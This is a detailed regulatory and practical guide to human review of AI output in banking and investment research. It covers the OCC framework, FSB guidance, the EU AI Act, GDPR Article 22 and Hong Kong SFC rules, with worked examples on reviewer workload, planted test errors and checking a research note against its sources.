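The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, gives its examiners a framework for judging how banks use generative AI and agents. The OCC explains in a footnote that "Super Intelligence" covers what the government used to call artificial intelligence, along with its promise and potential. The term follows an executive order from the autumn of 2026.

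The OCC's framework creates no new requirement. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves by it. By contrast, European Union law makes human oversight a legal duty for some AI systems, and Hong Kong has a rule on reviewing AI-assisted investment research.

The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, as when an officer approves each letter before it is sent. With a human on the loop, the system runs while a person actively watches and has the authority and the practical ability to intervene, as when letters go out automatically while an officer watches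 a dashboard and can stop them.

How closely a person should be involved may depend on the possible harm, how independently the system acts, whether the bank can undo the action, and the volume of work. Technical sophistication matters less. The OCC gives the example of a simple program that can start payments, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

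Having a person in the loop isn't enough. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity and authority, including the power to reject, change or halt what the system does. Requiring so many approvals that reviewers have too little time for each can undermine the control. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) quotes the OCC as calling this failure "a nominal click."

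Summaries of the framework can overstate it, which is a common error. Greenberg Traurig writes that a reviewer "may need" these things, but an article in the National Law Review uses "must have". The weaker wording fits the framework, which sets no requirements. A bank that copied "must have" into its policy would be treating a consideration for examiners as a rule.

The OCC disclosed in a footnote that it had prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the content. The footnote doesn't name the person or describe the checking. If a bank made the same statement about its customer letters, it would give an examiner very little evidence of how they were reviewed.

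### Three hundred letters a day

Suppose a compliance officer approves 300 AI-drafted customer letters in an eight-hour day. She has 96 seconds per letter if she does nothing else, or 72 if breaks, meetings and questions take two hours.

A typical letter might tell a customer that the bank charged a $12 monthly fee because the balance fell below $1,500 on 3 March. The reviewer has to check four claims: the fee, the minimum balance, the customer's actual balance and the date. At 72 seconds per letter, she has 18 seconds for each claim. General readers who had source passages in the CSIRO experiment took 33 seconds per claim. At that speed, each letter would take 132 seconds and the day's letters would take 11 hours.

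She therefore fails on capacity, and she could fail on the other three counts too:

- **Expertise:** she has to know which fees apply to which accounts.
- **Information:** she needs the fee schedule and the account record beside the letter, because the letter alone can't reveal a wrong balance.
- **Authority:** she must be able to stop the whole run. If she can only approve or reject one letter at a time, she can't act on the discovery that the model has applied an old fee to every student account.

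The bank could hire a second reviewer or reduce how much the officer has to check in each letter. If software copied the fee, the balance and the date directly from the bank's records, as SymGen does with table cells, the officer would mainly have to judge whether the fee applies and whether the explanation is right. Checking those two claims at 33 seconds each would take 66 seconds per letter, or five and a half hours for 300 letters. That would leave half an hour for corrections, enough for six letters at five minutes each. The schedule is tight, and it assumes that the records are correct and that the software copies from the right ones.

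The officer's approval also affects how risky the arrangement looks. The OCC sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. An agent that writes to customers on its own is in the second-highest tier. Support for a human decision can fall into the next tier down if a person must approve the result, the data are not very sensitive and the bank can reverse the outcome. Crowell & Moring suggests asking whether the AI assists an employee or effectively makes the decision. If the officer approves the letters without reading them, the AI is effectively writing to customers by itself, and a bank that used her approval to justify a lower tier has underestimated the risk.

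An examiner who noticed this could raise it, but could not base a formal finding on the framework alone. Under standards that took effect on 2 November 2026 at the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a "matter requiring attention" must involve either an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk. Hurried approvals do not automatically meet either test.

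Consumer protection law applies to a bank's letters to customers, whether a person or a language model wrote them. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes that the OCC mentions invented statements about fees, rates, account status and policies. The OCC suggests limiting what the system may state on its own, requiring verification where a mistake would matter more, and correcting errors promptly. After a failure, a bank may need to find every affected customer, work out what each one lost and have an independent reviewer confirm that the corrections are complete. Recording which model version wrote each letter makes this much easier.

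### Doubts about the person in the loop

Some regulators doubt that individual human approvals are a good control. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) thought maintaining overall accountability was more important than individual approvals. The FSB coordinates national financial authorities, including the American ones, and its recommendations are not binding.

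Three weeks later the FSB published a draft of its own guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight among the misconceptions that weaken oversight. It also describes real-time human monitoring of agents as impractical once a firm uses many of them. An agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, so monitoring it may require another AI.

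The CSIRO experiment supports some of this scepticism, since people given AI explanations missed most of the wrong answers. Under the OCC's tiers, a bank that counts on a weak reviewer may relax its other controls, so the reviewer could do more harm than good.

The argument from accountability also has a weakness, because accountability mostly works after the harm is done. An executive who answers for the letters can refund a fee, but by then a customer may have missed a rent payment. Without reviewers, the executive may not learn that the letters are wrong until a customer complains. Accountability gives the executive a reason to build good controls, which can include human review.

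But even that group caught about 40 percent of the errors, and without a reviewer all of them would have gone through. The draft keeps human oversight as one of its twelve practices. The FSB argues that effective oversight improves decisions, prevents harm and gives people a way to seek redress. It also recommends recording when people overrule the AI and using the pattern to improve the system. In the letters example, twenty rejections for the same outdated fee would lead the bank to the faulty source document.

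The FSB wants people to have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, so that oversight is meaningful. The summaries of the OCC's test don't mention incentive. It matters here because if the bank measures the officer by how many letters she clears, every rejection counts against her. The FSB suggests rewarding the quality of her decisions instead.

The FSB's description of a human on the loop is looser than the OCC's. It covers people who step in only periodically or when needed, and its example is a chatbot that brings in a human when it detects that a customer is frustrated. This trigger would miss many wrong answers, because a customer who hears a confident, polite but incorrect explanation of a fee has no reason to be frustrated until the charge appears.

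### Deciding which letters a person must read

The FSB's final guidance came out on 15 October 2026 and kept human review, with more emphasis on where it is needed. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. Infocom, a Greek news site, adds that the intensity of oversight depends on how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use is.

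The FSB also dropped the draft's advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the replacement, that agents "do not reason like humans", and a warning that their behaviour can change when they get new tools or prompts. Managers often check a trusted employee's work less, but an agent's good record is weaker evidence of reliability if the bank has since changed the agent's instructions or access to data.

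Triggers would let the compliance officer review some of the 300 letters more carefully than others. Suppose six letters a day are wrong, four of them among the 60 that announce a new charge or refuse a request. Suppose also that she catches 81 percent of errors when she takes the full 132 seconds and 40 percent when she hurries. These are the rates in the CSIRO study for readers given source passages and AI explanations, respectively. Both rates come from general readers, and applying the lower one to a hurried officer is an assumption.

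| What the officer does | Time | Wrong letters sent |
|---|---|---|
| Approves all 300 in a hurry | 6 hours | 3.6 |
| Fully checks the 60 risky letters and 103 others chosen at random | 6 hours | 2.1 |
| Fully checks all 300 | 11 hours | 1.1 |

In the same six hours, the reviewer lets through fewer errors by reading some of the letters carefully than by rushing through all of them. But if she still caught more than about 66 percent of errors at 72 seconds per letter, reviewing every letter would be better. The bank also has to predict which letters are risky, and a poor prediction would remove much of the gain.

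Under the selective policy, 137 letters go out unread. The reviewer is at most on the loop for those, so she should finish the random checks before the batch goes out and be able to hold the whole batch if the same error appears twice. A bank that wants a human in the loop for every letter needs about two reviewers.

The bank also needs to know whether the reviewer is checking the letters. The FSB's draft recommends investigating people who approve everything without changes, but approval rates aren't very informative when the drafts are good. If six of 300 letters are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98 percent and someone who never reads them approves 100 percent. Timing is more useful, since 300 approvals in an hour allow 12 seconds each. Planting errors in some letters works better still. A reviewer who catches 81 percent of errors would miss three planted ones in a row less than one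 time in a hundred, so three misses strongly suggest that she is approving letters without reading them or can't do the job in the time she has. The software has to hold back the planted letters even if she approves them, so that no customer receives one.

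## Human oversight in European Union law

The framework for American bank examiners creates no requirements, but parts of European Union law make human oversight of AI a legal duty. The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that software makes about them. Neither law requires firms to show reviewers the source passages, and most AI drafting in law and finance falls outside their strictest rules.

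### Who must make oversight possible

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Overseers must be able to notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

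The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system gives people information or recommendations for their decisions, such as a tool that drafts credit assessments.

Awareness of automation bias may not change much. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should regulate the bias instead of only requiring awareness of it. A notice that AI makes mistakes might help a provider comply, but it would not give a hurried reviewer more time.

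Article 14 also mentions "interpretation tools", which a provider might offer in the form of explanations written by a model. In the CSIRO experiment, people who saw such explanations missed most of the wrong answers, so the explanations could make automation bias worse.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. This resembles the American examiners' list, but it will be binding. The Act doesn't define support, but it surely includes enough time to do the work. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, says an organisation chart is not enough to document how oversight is assigned.

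Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, monitor how it works, and tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them. Banks and insurers meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, but they must still assign competent overseers.

### Which legal and financial uses are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces the list, which includes three that concern lawyers and financial firms:

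- evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals or setting their credit scores, except to detect financial fraud;
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance;
- helping judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

These categories are narrower than they sound. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists examples that fall outside them. A tool that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid is outside the insurance category, even though a wrong refusal could hurt a customer more than a high premium. Software that monitors existing borrowers for a bank's internal risk control is outside the credit category.

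A contract summary, a research note about a company or a compliance memo usually falls outside all three categories, because it doesn't evaluate an individual or assist a court. Lawyers aren't judicial authorities, so a research tool for law firms is not high-risk under the third category, but the same tool could be if its maker intended it for judges.

Under Article 6, a system with a listed use is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document its reasons and register the system. The exception never applies if the system profiles individuals, which means using automated processing to evaluate personal aspects such as their health or finances.

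An AI system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about an application for care benefits is high-risk because its answers influence the handler's decision. A tool that only summarises medical reports for a similar decision is exempt, provided that the handler must review the relevant information in the reports.

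These examples may change. The European Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May, and Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### A contract summariser, a loan memo and a judge's assistant

To classify a tool, a firm first compares the tool's intended purpose with Annex III. If the purpose matches, the firm checks whether the exception applies.

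Suppose a company uses a tool that summarises supply contracts and shows the relevant clause beside each claim. Its purpose matches nothing in Annex III, so it is not high-risk and does not need the exception. Mondaq reports that the draft guidelines base a system's intended purpose on its instructions, technical documentation and promotional material, and treat the whole system as high-risk if one of its intended functions is. If the provider also advertised the summariser as a way for arbitrators to apply the law to a dispute, the entire product could therefore become high-risk.

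A second tool reads the payslips and bank statements in a consumer's loan application and drafts a memo for the loan officer, with a rating from A to E. The tool falls under the entry on creditworthiness. The exception doesn't apply because rating a person's finances is profiling. The tool is therefore high-risk however carefully the officer checks the memo. If the borrower were a company, the entry would not apply.

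The bank would have a better case if the tool gave no rating. If the tool only summarised the documents and the officer had to review them before deciding, the bank could compare its summaries with the exempt summaries of medical reports. But a phrase in the summary such as "the applicant can comfortably afford the repayments" would be an evaluation and would weaken that argument.

In the third example, a judge enters the facts of a case, and an assistant selects precedents and suggests how they apply. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page puts this system in the judicial category and rules out the exception because the system influences the decision. A search engine that finds cases by keyword or area of law is not high-risk.

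Summaries of published decisions in a public case law database are also exempt, which seems generous. A summary that reported the opposite outcome, as Westlaw's answer on *Robers* did, could mislead a judge who didn't open the decision.

### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force six days earlier and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone Article 50, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content.

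| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 50, labels on published text | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act Article 50, machine-readable marks from AI systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26, uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26, AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

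If the loan tool is in use before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A bank that later replaces the tool's language model may struggle to argue that the design has not changed significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities, which would probably include the judge's assistant, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

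### Reviewing a text instead of labelling it

Article 50 already requires organisations to disclose when they have used AI to write or alter a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act doesn't require this review, so a firm can instead publish the text with a label, though other laws against misleading statements still apply.

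The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat a text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group can read it, even if they have to pay. A report with investor information that a listed company posts on its website is covered, but a consultant's compliance advice to a client and a firm's internal documents are not. A broker's research note is probably covered if it goes to thousands of subscribers and discusses an economic question of public interest, but not if it goes to a handful of clients.

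Human review requires someone with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval don't count. Larry Mason would have had difficulty meeting this standard because he didn't read the cases in the Chicago brief.

The Commission doesn't specify how many facts the reviewer must check. Reading only the claims that an automatic checker flags would be risky, because no person would review the rest. Checking every claim in a 150-claim investor report beside a passage would take about 83 minutes at the CSIRO participants' speed of 33 seconds per claim. Financial passages would probably take longer, but the work would still be modest for a document that investors rely on.

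If AI makes a substantive change after the review, the exemption no longer applies. If a company had AI correct an investor report after review, as the lawyer in the Lowe's case did with his brief, it would have to label the report or have someone review it again. Changes after approval are easy to miss, so the review record should identify the exact version the reviewer approved.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

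### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR applies whether or not a system is high-risk under the AI Act. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refused loan can. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

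Whether Article 22 applies depends partly on when a person becomes involved. If a loan officer assesses the application and makes the decision herself, it is not based solely on automated processing, so Article 22 doesn't apply. If software refuses the loan and an employee reconsiders it after a complaint, the original refusal was still automated, and the bank needs one of the exceptions to justify it.

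European data protection authorities say in guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An officer who refuses everyone rated D without opening the file would not meet this standard.

Human approval may also come too late in the process. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. Having a bank employee approve the loan does not change this if the employee follows the score.

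The 2026 amendment to the AI Act left the GDPR unchanged. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the amendment as part of a wider package that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The package also included a proposal to reword Article 22 of the GDPR, so a firm that relies on it should check its current wording.

### Source passages under these rules

Source passages could still help a firm meet all of these rules. They make the required fact-checking of the investor report faster, and the review record can show that someone did it. They also give the officer using the loan tool a way to detect errors, which Article 14 requires the provider to make possible.

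Suppose the loan memo gives the applicant's monthly income as €2,400 and rates her D. The passage beside the figure is a matching line from a payslip. But she has a second job, and that payslip is elsewhere in the file. An officer who sees only the passage would approve the figure and probably accept the rating. To consider all the relevant data, the officer has to open the file, so the screen should list every document the applicant submitted and mark those that the memo doesn't cite.

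A passage also can't show whether D is the right rating for someone with that income. The officer needs to know the bank's lending criteria and how the tool applies them, and she needs the authority to change the rating. If the screen lets her correct only the income, she can't override the rating, which is the part of the output that matters most to the applicant.

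## Investment research in Hong Kong: the review rule and a workflow to meet it

Hong Kong's securities regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), treats investment research as a high-risk use of language models, whereas a research note about a company usually falls outside the high-risk categories of the European Union's AI Act. The SFC licenses the city's brokers, fund managers and investment advisers. Its circular on generative AI took effect when it was issued on 12 November 2024. Freshfields' *Hong Kong financial regulators issue rules on the use of AI* (2024) calls the circular mandatory, although the SFC promised to be pragmatic with firms that needed time to adapt.

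### Which uses need a human reviewer

Under the SFC's circular, which ComplianceDirect reprinted in a newsletter, using a language model to give investors or clients investment recommendations, advice or research is generally high-risk. The SFC's reason is that a bad answer could lead the firm to recommend an unsuitable product or mislead an investor. Senior managers also have to look for other high-risk uses by considering how inaccurate output could harm clients.

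A summary of a company filing is not on the SFC's list if only the firm's own fund manager reads it. If an analyst later pastes the summary into a note for clients, it becomes research and needs the extra checks.

For high-risk uses, firms should take four measures beyond the general ones:

- validate and monitor the model, so that its factual accuracy is good enough for the use;
- have a human in the loop check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user;
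- test whether the answer changes when someone rewords the prompt;
- tell clients, every time they interact with the model, that it is AI and may be wrong.

An analyst can easily run the rewording test by asking for a company's first-half revenue, then asking how much the company sold between January and June. If the model gives two different figures, at least one needs explaining. The disclosure measure mainly concerns chatbots, because a client who reads a finished research note doesn't interact with the model.

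Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024) points out that firms must keep testing and monitoring models in high-risk uses even when a person reviews the output. Firms should also assess products that vendors advertise as free of hallucinations, and they remain accountable for the output of any product they buy.

A firm that adds retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to someone else's model takes on further duties, because the SFC counts this as developing a model. Where practicable, the people who build the tool should not be the ones who validate and monitor it. A firm that buys a finished product and only adjusts its settings avoids the development duties but still has to validate and monitor the product.

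The circular doesn't explain how to check factual accuracy. It doesn't mention source passages, the share of claims to read or a second reviewer, so each firm has to design its own review.

### When nobody can read everything

The SFC allows some flexibility on human review, depending on the use, according to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024). A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* gives the example of communications surveillance, in which a firm monitors its staff's messages for misconduct.

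Suppose a surveillance model reads 50,000 messages a day and flags 200. If a person had to review every message at ten seconds each, it would take about 139 hours, and the model would save no work. A sensible alternative is for people to read the 200 flagged messages and a random sample of the others. Surveillance isn't on the SFC's general list of high-risk uses, so the human review measure may not apply to it.

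A&O Shearman describes the flexibility as case by case. ComplianceDirect's reprint, which has no footnotes, does not mention it, so a firm should ask the SFC before relying on it. A research note would be a weak candidate for it anyway, because a person can read the whole note in an afternoon.

### Agents and the rule in 2026

The SFC has not withdrawn the 2024 circular. Davis Polk's *Hong Kong SFC calls for enhanced cybersecurity measures to combat AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that the regulator repeated its message in a June 2026 cybersecurity circular.

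The SFC is planning guidance on AI agents. In a survey of 20 large financial firms and their 78 licensed affiliates in Hong Kong, 30 percent already used agents in their business and 25 percent were running pilots. The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026) reports that Julia Leung, the SFC's chief executive, called human review of every intermediate step unrealistic. She also warned that agents can compound errors from one step to the next.

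Leung would let agents work more independently where the impact is small and the firm can undo the action, as in back-office processes and surveillance. According to *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, she wants stricter safeguards for investment advice, portfolio decisions and trading.

The Hong Kong news site HK01 reports in *代理型AI席捲金融業！* that the SFC wants controls in proportion to an application's powers and possible impact, instead of human approval for every output or action. This does not end human review for research notes, because the planned guidance does not yet exist and the 2024 measures for investment research still apply.

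Suppose an agent runs 60 searches, opens 12 filings and drafts a note. On a reasonable reading of the review rule, a person has to check the note but doesn't have to approve each search. If the agent opened last year's filing by mistake, the reviewer can catch this only if the screen shows which document each passage comes from.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA, 2024), the city's banking regulator, told banks in a circular to keep humans in control of generative AI so that its output is accurate and unbiased. Freshfields describes the circular as not legally binding. In October 2026 the HKMA replaced its 2019 AI principles with guidance that calls for clear ownership and human oversight throughout a system's life, according to The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking*.

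### A review of 80 claims

Suppose a model drafts a note that recommends buying shares in a fictional Hong Kong retailer. The note has 80 claims: 20 quoted, 32 paraphrased, 18 calculated and 10 opinions. The SFC's rule requires only that a person check the facts. The workflow below adds steps to make that check more reliable, though some have stronger evidence than others.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
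| Label each claim by type | Judgement |
| Show the source passage beside the claim | Experiments with general readers and students |
| Add the surrounding text and a link to the full document | Mostly judgement |
| Have the reviewer decide before seeing a machine's verdict | An experiment on AI explanations, which did not test this order |
| Offer four verdicts, including "cannot tell" | Judgement |
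| Search separately for omissions | Judgement |
| Give a second reviewer the claims that move the recommendation | Judgement |
| Plant errors in the queue | Experiments with image searches |
| Keep a log | Judgement |

None of the experiments involved financial analysts, so even the steps with the best support need testing in the firm that adopts them.

The label tells the reviewer what to look for:

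| Label | Example | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | Revenue was HK$4.48 billion | Right line, period and unit |
| Paraphrased | Management expects rents to fall | The claim is no stronger or broader than the passage |
| Calculated | Revenue rose 12 percent | Right figures and right formula |
| Opinion | The shares look cheap | The facts behind it are correct, and a reader can tell that it is an opinion |

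The model can propose the labels, but the reviewer must be able to change them. Opinions need particular care because the model can include factual claims in them. "The retailer should keep its lead in the market" is a forecast, but it also states that the retailer leads the market now, and that claim needs a source.

If quotations are checked by text search, and figures are copied from named table cells, the reviewer only has to judge whether each quotation or cell is the right one.

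For text, the screen should show at least the paragraphs before and after the passage, since a company may describe a risk in one paragraph and explain in the next how it has insured against it. For tables, it should show the title, column headings, unit and footnotes. The link should open the full document at the cited place. If it opens on the first page, the reviewer has to search a 200-page annual report, and after a few times she will probably stop opening it.

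The reviewer then chooses one of four verdicts:

- **Supported:** the source backs the whole claim.
- **Partly supported:** it backs only some of the claim, or a weaker version.
- **Unsupported:** it contradicts the claim or doesn't address it.
- **Cannot tell:** the reviewer needs more of the document or another person's help.

Freshfields' summary of the SFC circular shows why a "partly supported" label is useful. It lists, among the measures for high-risk uses, a duty to notify the SFC of any changes to the AI model. The circular instead reminds firms of existing rules on notifying the SFC about significant changes in their business and services. A duty to notify does exist, but the summary gives it a different and much broader trigger. A reviewer who could only choose "supported" or "unsupported" might well mark the claim as supported, since both texts concern notifying the SFC.

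A claim with any verdict other than "supported" should go back for correction or further checking. Reviewers will sometimes disagree about whether a claim is partly supported or unsupported, but this does no harm because the claim goes back either way.

The screen shows the machine's verdict only after the reviewer has recorded hers. In the CSIRO experiment, people who started with an AI explanation missed about three in five of the wrong answers. The experiment didn't test deciding first and seeing the explanation afterwards, so the benefit of this order is an inference. The reviewer also has to read all 80 claims, because a checker would have to run first to choose which ones she reads.

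If the machine's verdict differs from hers, she looks at the claim again. Before changing a rejection to an approval, she should have to mark the words in the source that changed her mind. This takes a few seconds and stops her from approving a claim just because the machine's answer sounds confident.

### One revenue claim against its table

The draft note states that "revenue rose 12 percent to HK$4.48 billion in the first half of 2026". The invented retailer's interim report contains this table:

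| HK$ million | Six months to 30 June 2026 | Six months to 30 June 2025 (restated) | Year to 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,480 | 4,150 | 8,700 |

According to a footnote, the company now counts delivery fees as revenue, so it raised its revenue figure for the first half of 2025 from the HK$4,000 million it originally published.

The sentence contains two claims, a quoted revenue figure and a calculated growth rate. The reviewer checks them in four steps.

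1. **Period.** The note refers to the first half of 2026, and 4,480 is in the column for the six months to 30 June 2026. The period is correct.
2. **Unit.** The table is in millions of Hong Kong dollars, so 4,480 means HK$4.48 billion. The quoted claim is supported.
3. **Restated figure.** The fair comparison is with 4,150, because that figure counts delivery fees in the same way as the 2026 figure.
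4. **Arithmetic.** The increase is 4,480 − 4,150 = 330. Dividing 330 by 4,150 gives 7.95 percent, or about 8 percent.

The growth rate is therefore unsupported. The model used the figure in last year's report, and (4,480 − 4,000) / 4,000 is exactly 12 percent. Because both figures came from real reports, a reviewer who looked up 4,000 in the old report and redid the division would approve the claim. So would a program that checked only the two cited figures.

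The error is visible only in the heading and footnote of the new table, so before calculating a growth rate, it makes sense to look for the word "restated" and take both figures from the latest report.

### Claims that could change the recommendation

The wrong growth rate also affects the recommendation. Suppose the note forecasts earnings of HK$0.80 per share and values the shares at 15 times earnings, which gives a target price of HK$12.00. The shares trade at HK$10.20, so the target is 17.6 percent higher. The firm recommends buying when the gap is at least 15 percent.

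The recommendation holds only if the target is at least HK$11.73, which requires earnings of about HK$0.782 per share. The earnings forecast can therefore fall by only about 2 percent before the advice changes.

Suppose the model assumed full-year revenue growth of 12 percent and constant profit margins. With growth of 8 percent, forecast earnings fall to 0.80 × 1.08 / 1.12, or HK$0.771. The target becomes HK$11.57, which is 13.4 percent above the share price, and a "buy" rating no longer meets the firm's rule.

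The same calculation can identify which claims need a second reviewer. If a plausible error in a claim could push the target below HK$11.73, both people check it. The growth rate, profit margin, tax rate, number of shares and the multiple of 15 would probably all qualify, but the number of shops in Kowloon would not. Perhaps 12 claims in an 80-claim note would qualify, and fewer if the target were further above HK$11.73.

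The second reviewer should work without seeing the first reviewer's verdict, and a rejection by either should send the claim back. Both may still miss the same error, because a restatement in a footnote is easy to overlook.

### Looking for what the note left out

Suppose the retailer's annual report mentions, in its section on events after the year end, that the landlord will not renew the lease on the retailer's largest shop. The model left this out, so reviewing the 80 claims would not reveal the omission.

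The second reviewer is the best person to look for omissions because she hasn't read the whole draft. She starts with the company's documents and spends about 25 minutes listing what an investor would want to know. She looks at later events, the auditor's comments, debts that fall due soon, and announcements since the last report. She opens the note only after finishing her list, and then compares the two.

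Starting with the sources matters because a fluent draft influences which topics seem important. A program can also list relevant points missing from the note, but she should finish her own list before seeing it, for the same reason that she records her verdicts before seeing the machine's.

The omission check arguably goes beyond the SFC's measure, which mentions factual accuracy, because an omission doesn't make any sentence false. But the SFC's stated concern is that a model's output could misinform investors, and leaving out the lost lease would do that.

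### Planting errors without publishing them

For each note, the software copies four claims and changes one detail in each copy, for example by altering the period or unit or by replacing "may" with "will". The changes should be small, because a reviewer could catch an obvious error without reading the tables carefully.

The altered claims exist only in the review queue. The software keeps the note in a separate file and builds the client's version from it, so a planted error can't reach a client even if the reviewer approves it. When she has finished, the screen shows her the four altered claims and their originals, and she then reviews the originals. She reads 84 claims in all.

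The screen shows feedback only at the end because people tend to miss fewer rare errors when they don't get it after every judgement. Reviewers can instead get immediate feedback from a practice batch once a day, before the first note.

The results from one note are weak evidence of how well a reviewer catches errors. With four planted errors per note, a reviewer who catches 81 percent of errors would miss at least one in more than half of her notes. If she catches 32 of the 40 errors planted across ten notes, her measured detection rate is 80 percent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 91 percent.

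A firm can also use the rate to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose she found 48 real errors in the same ten notes. If she catches 80 percent, there were about 48 / 0.8 = 60, so about 12 remain, or roughly one per note. This assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If she catches only 60 percent of real errors, there were about 80 and she missed about 32.

Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted errors, but not how many or where. They should also know how the firm uses the results. If it uses them to rank staff, some reviewers will reject anything doubtful, and the false rejection rate will rise.

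### What the log records

The log entry for the growth claim could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and label | Revenue rose 12 percent; calculated |
| Source | Interim report 2026, page 14, and the version saved |
| Reviewer's verdict | Unsupported |
| Reason | The 2025 figure is the one before restatement; growth is 8 percent |
| Machine's verdict, shown afterwards | Supported |
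| Second reviewer's verdict | Unsupported |
| Time on the claim | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Model version and prompt | Stored with the draft |
| Claims that depend on it | Revenue forecast, earnings forecast, target price, recommendation |
| Correction | Revenue rose 8 percent; approved in version 3 |

The line for dependent claims is easy to leave out. If someone corrects a figure from 12 to 8 percent, the note would still show the old forecast and target price, which both reviewers may already have approved. The software should reopen every claim that depends on a corrected claim, and any claim whose wording changes after approval.

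The SFC expects firms to document the results of their model testing, validation and monitoring. The circular doesn't mention a log of individual claims, but the log helps with monitoring. If the share of unsupported claims doubles the month after the vendor updates the model, the firm has a reason to validate it again. If an SFC inspector asks whether a human reviewed a particular note, the firm can use the log to show who checked each figure and how long it took.

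The log also records mistakes by named people, and investors who lose money on the recommendation may ask a court for the log. A firm should therefore decide early, preferably with legal advice, who may read it and how long to keep it.

### Forty-four minutes, or half a day

The CSIRO participants took 33 seconds per answer with source passages and 46 seconds with the full article. At those rates, 80 claims would take 44 minutes with passages and 61 minutes with full documents.

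Professionals will probably need more time. An analyst reads tables, footnotes and accounting terms instead of short news articles, judges 80 claims instead of 15, chooses among four verdicts and writes down reasons. Calculated claims take longest. Checking the growth rate, for example, required two figures, a footnote and a division. An analyst who knows the company well will check some claims faster, but will also be tempted to approve figures from memory.

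A more realistic budget might look like this. The minutes are guesses, and a firm should replace them with the times in its log.

| Task | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted claims | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Paraphrased claims | 32 | 1.5 | 48 |
| Calculated claims | 18 | 3 | 54 |
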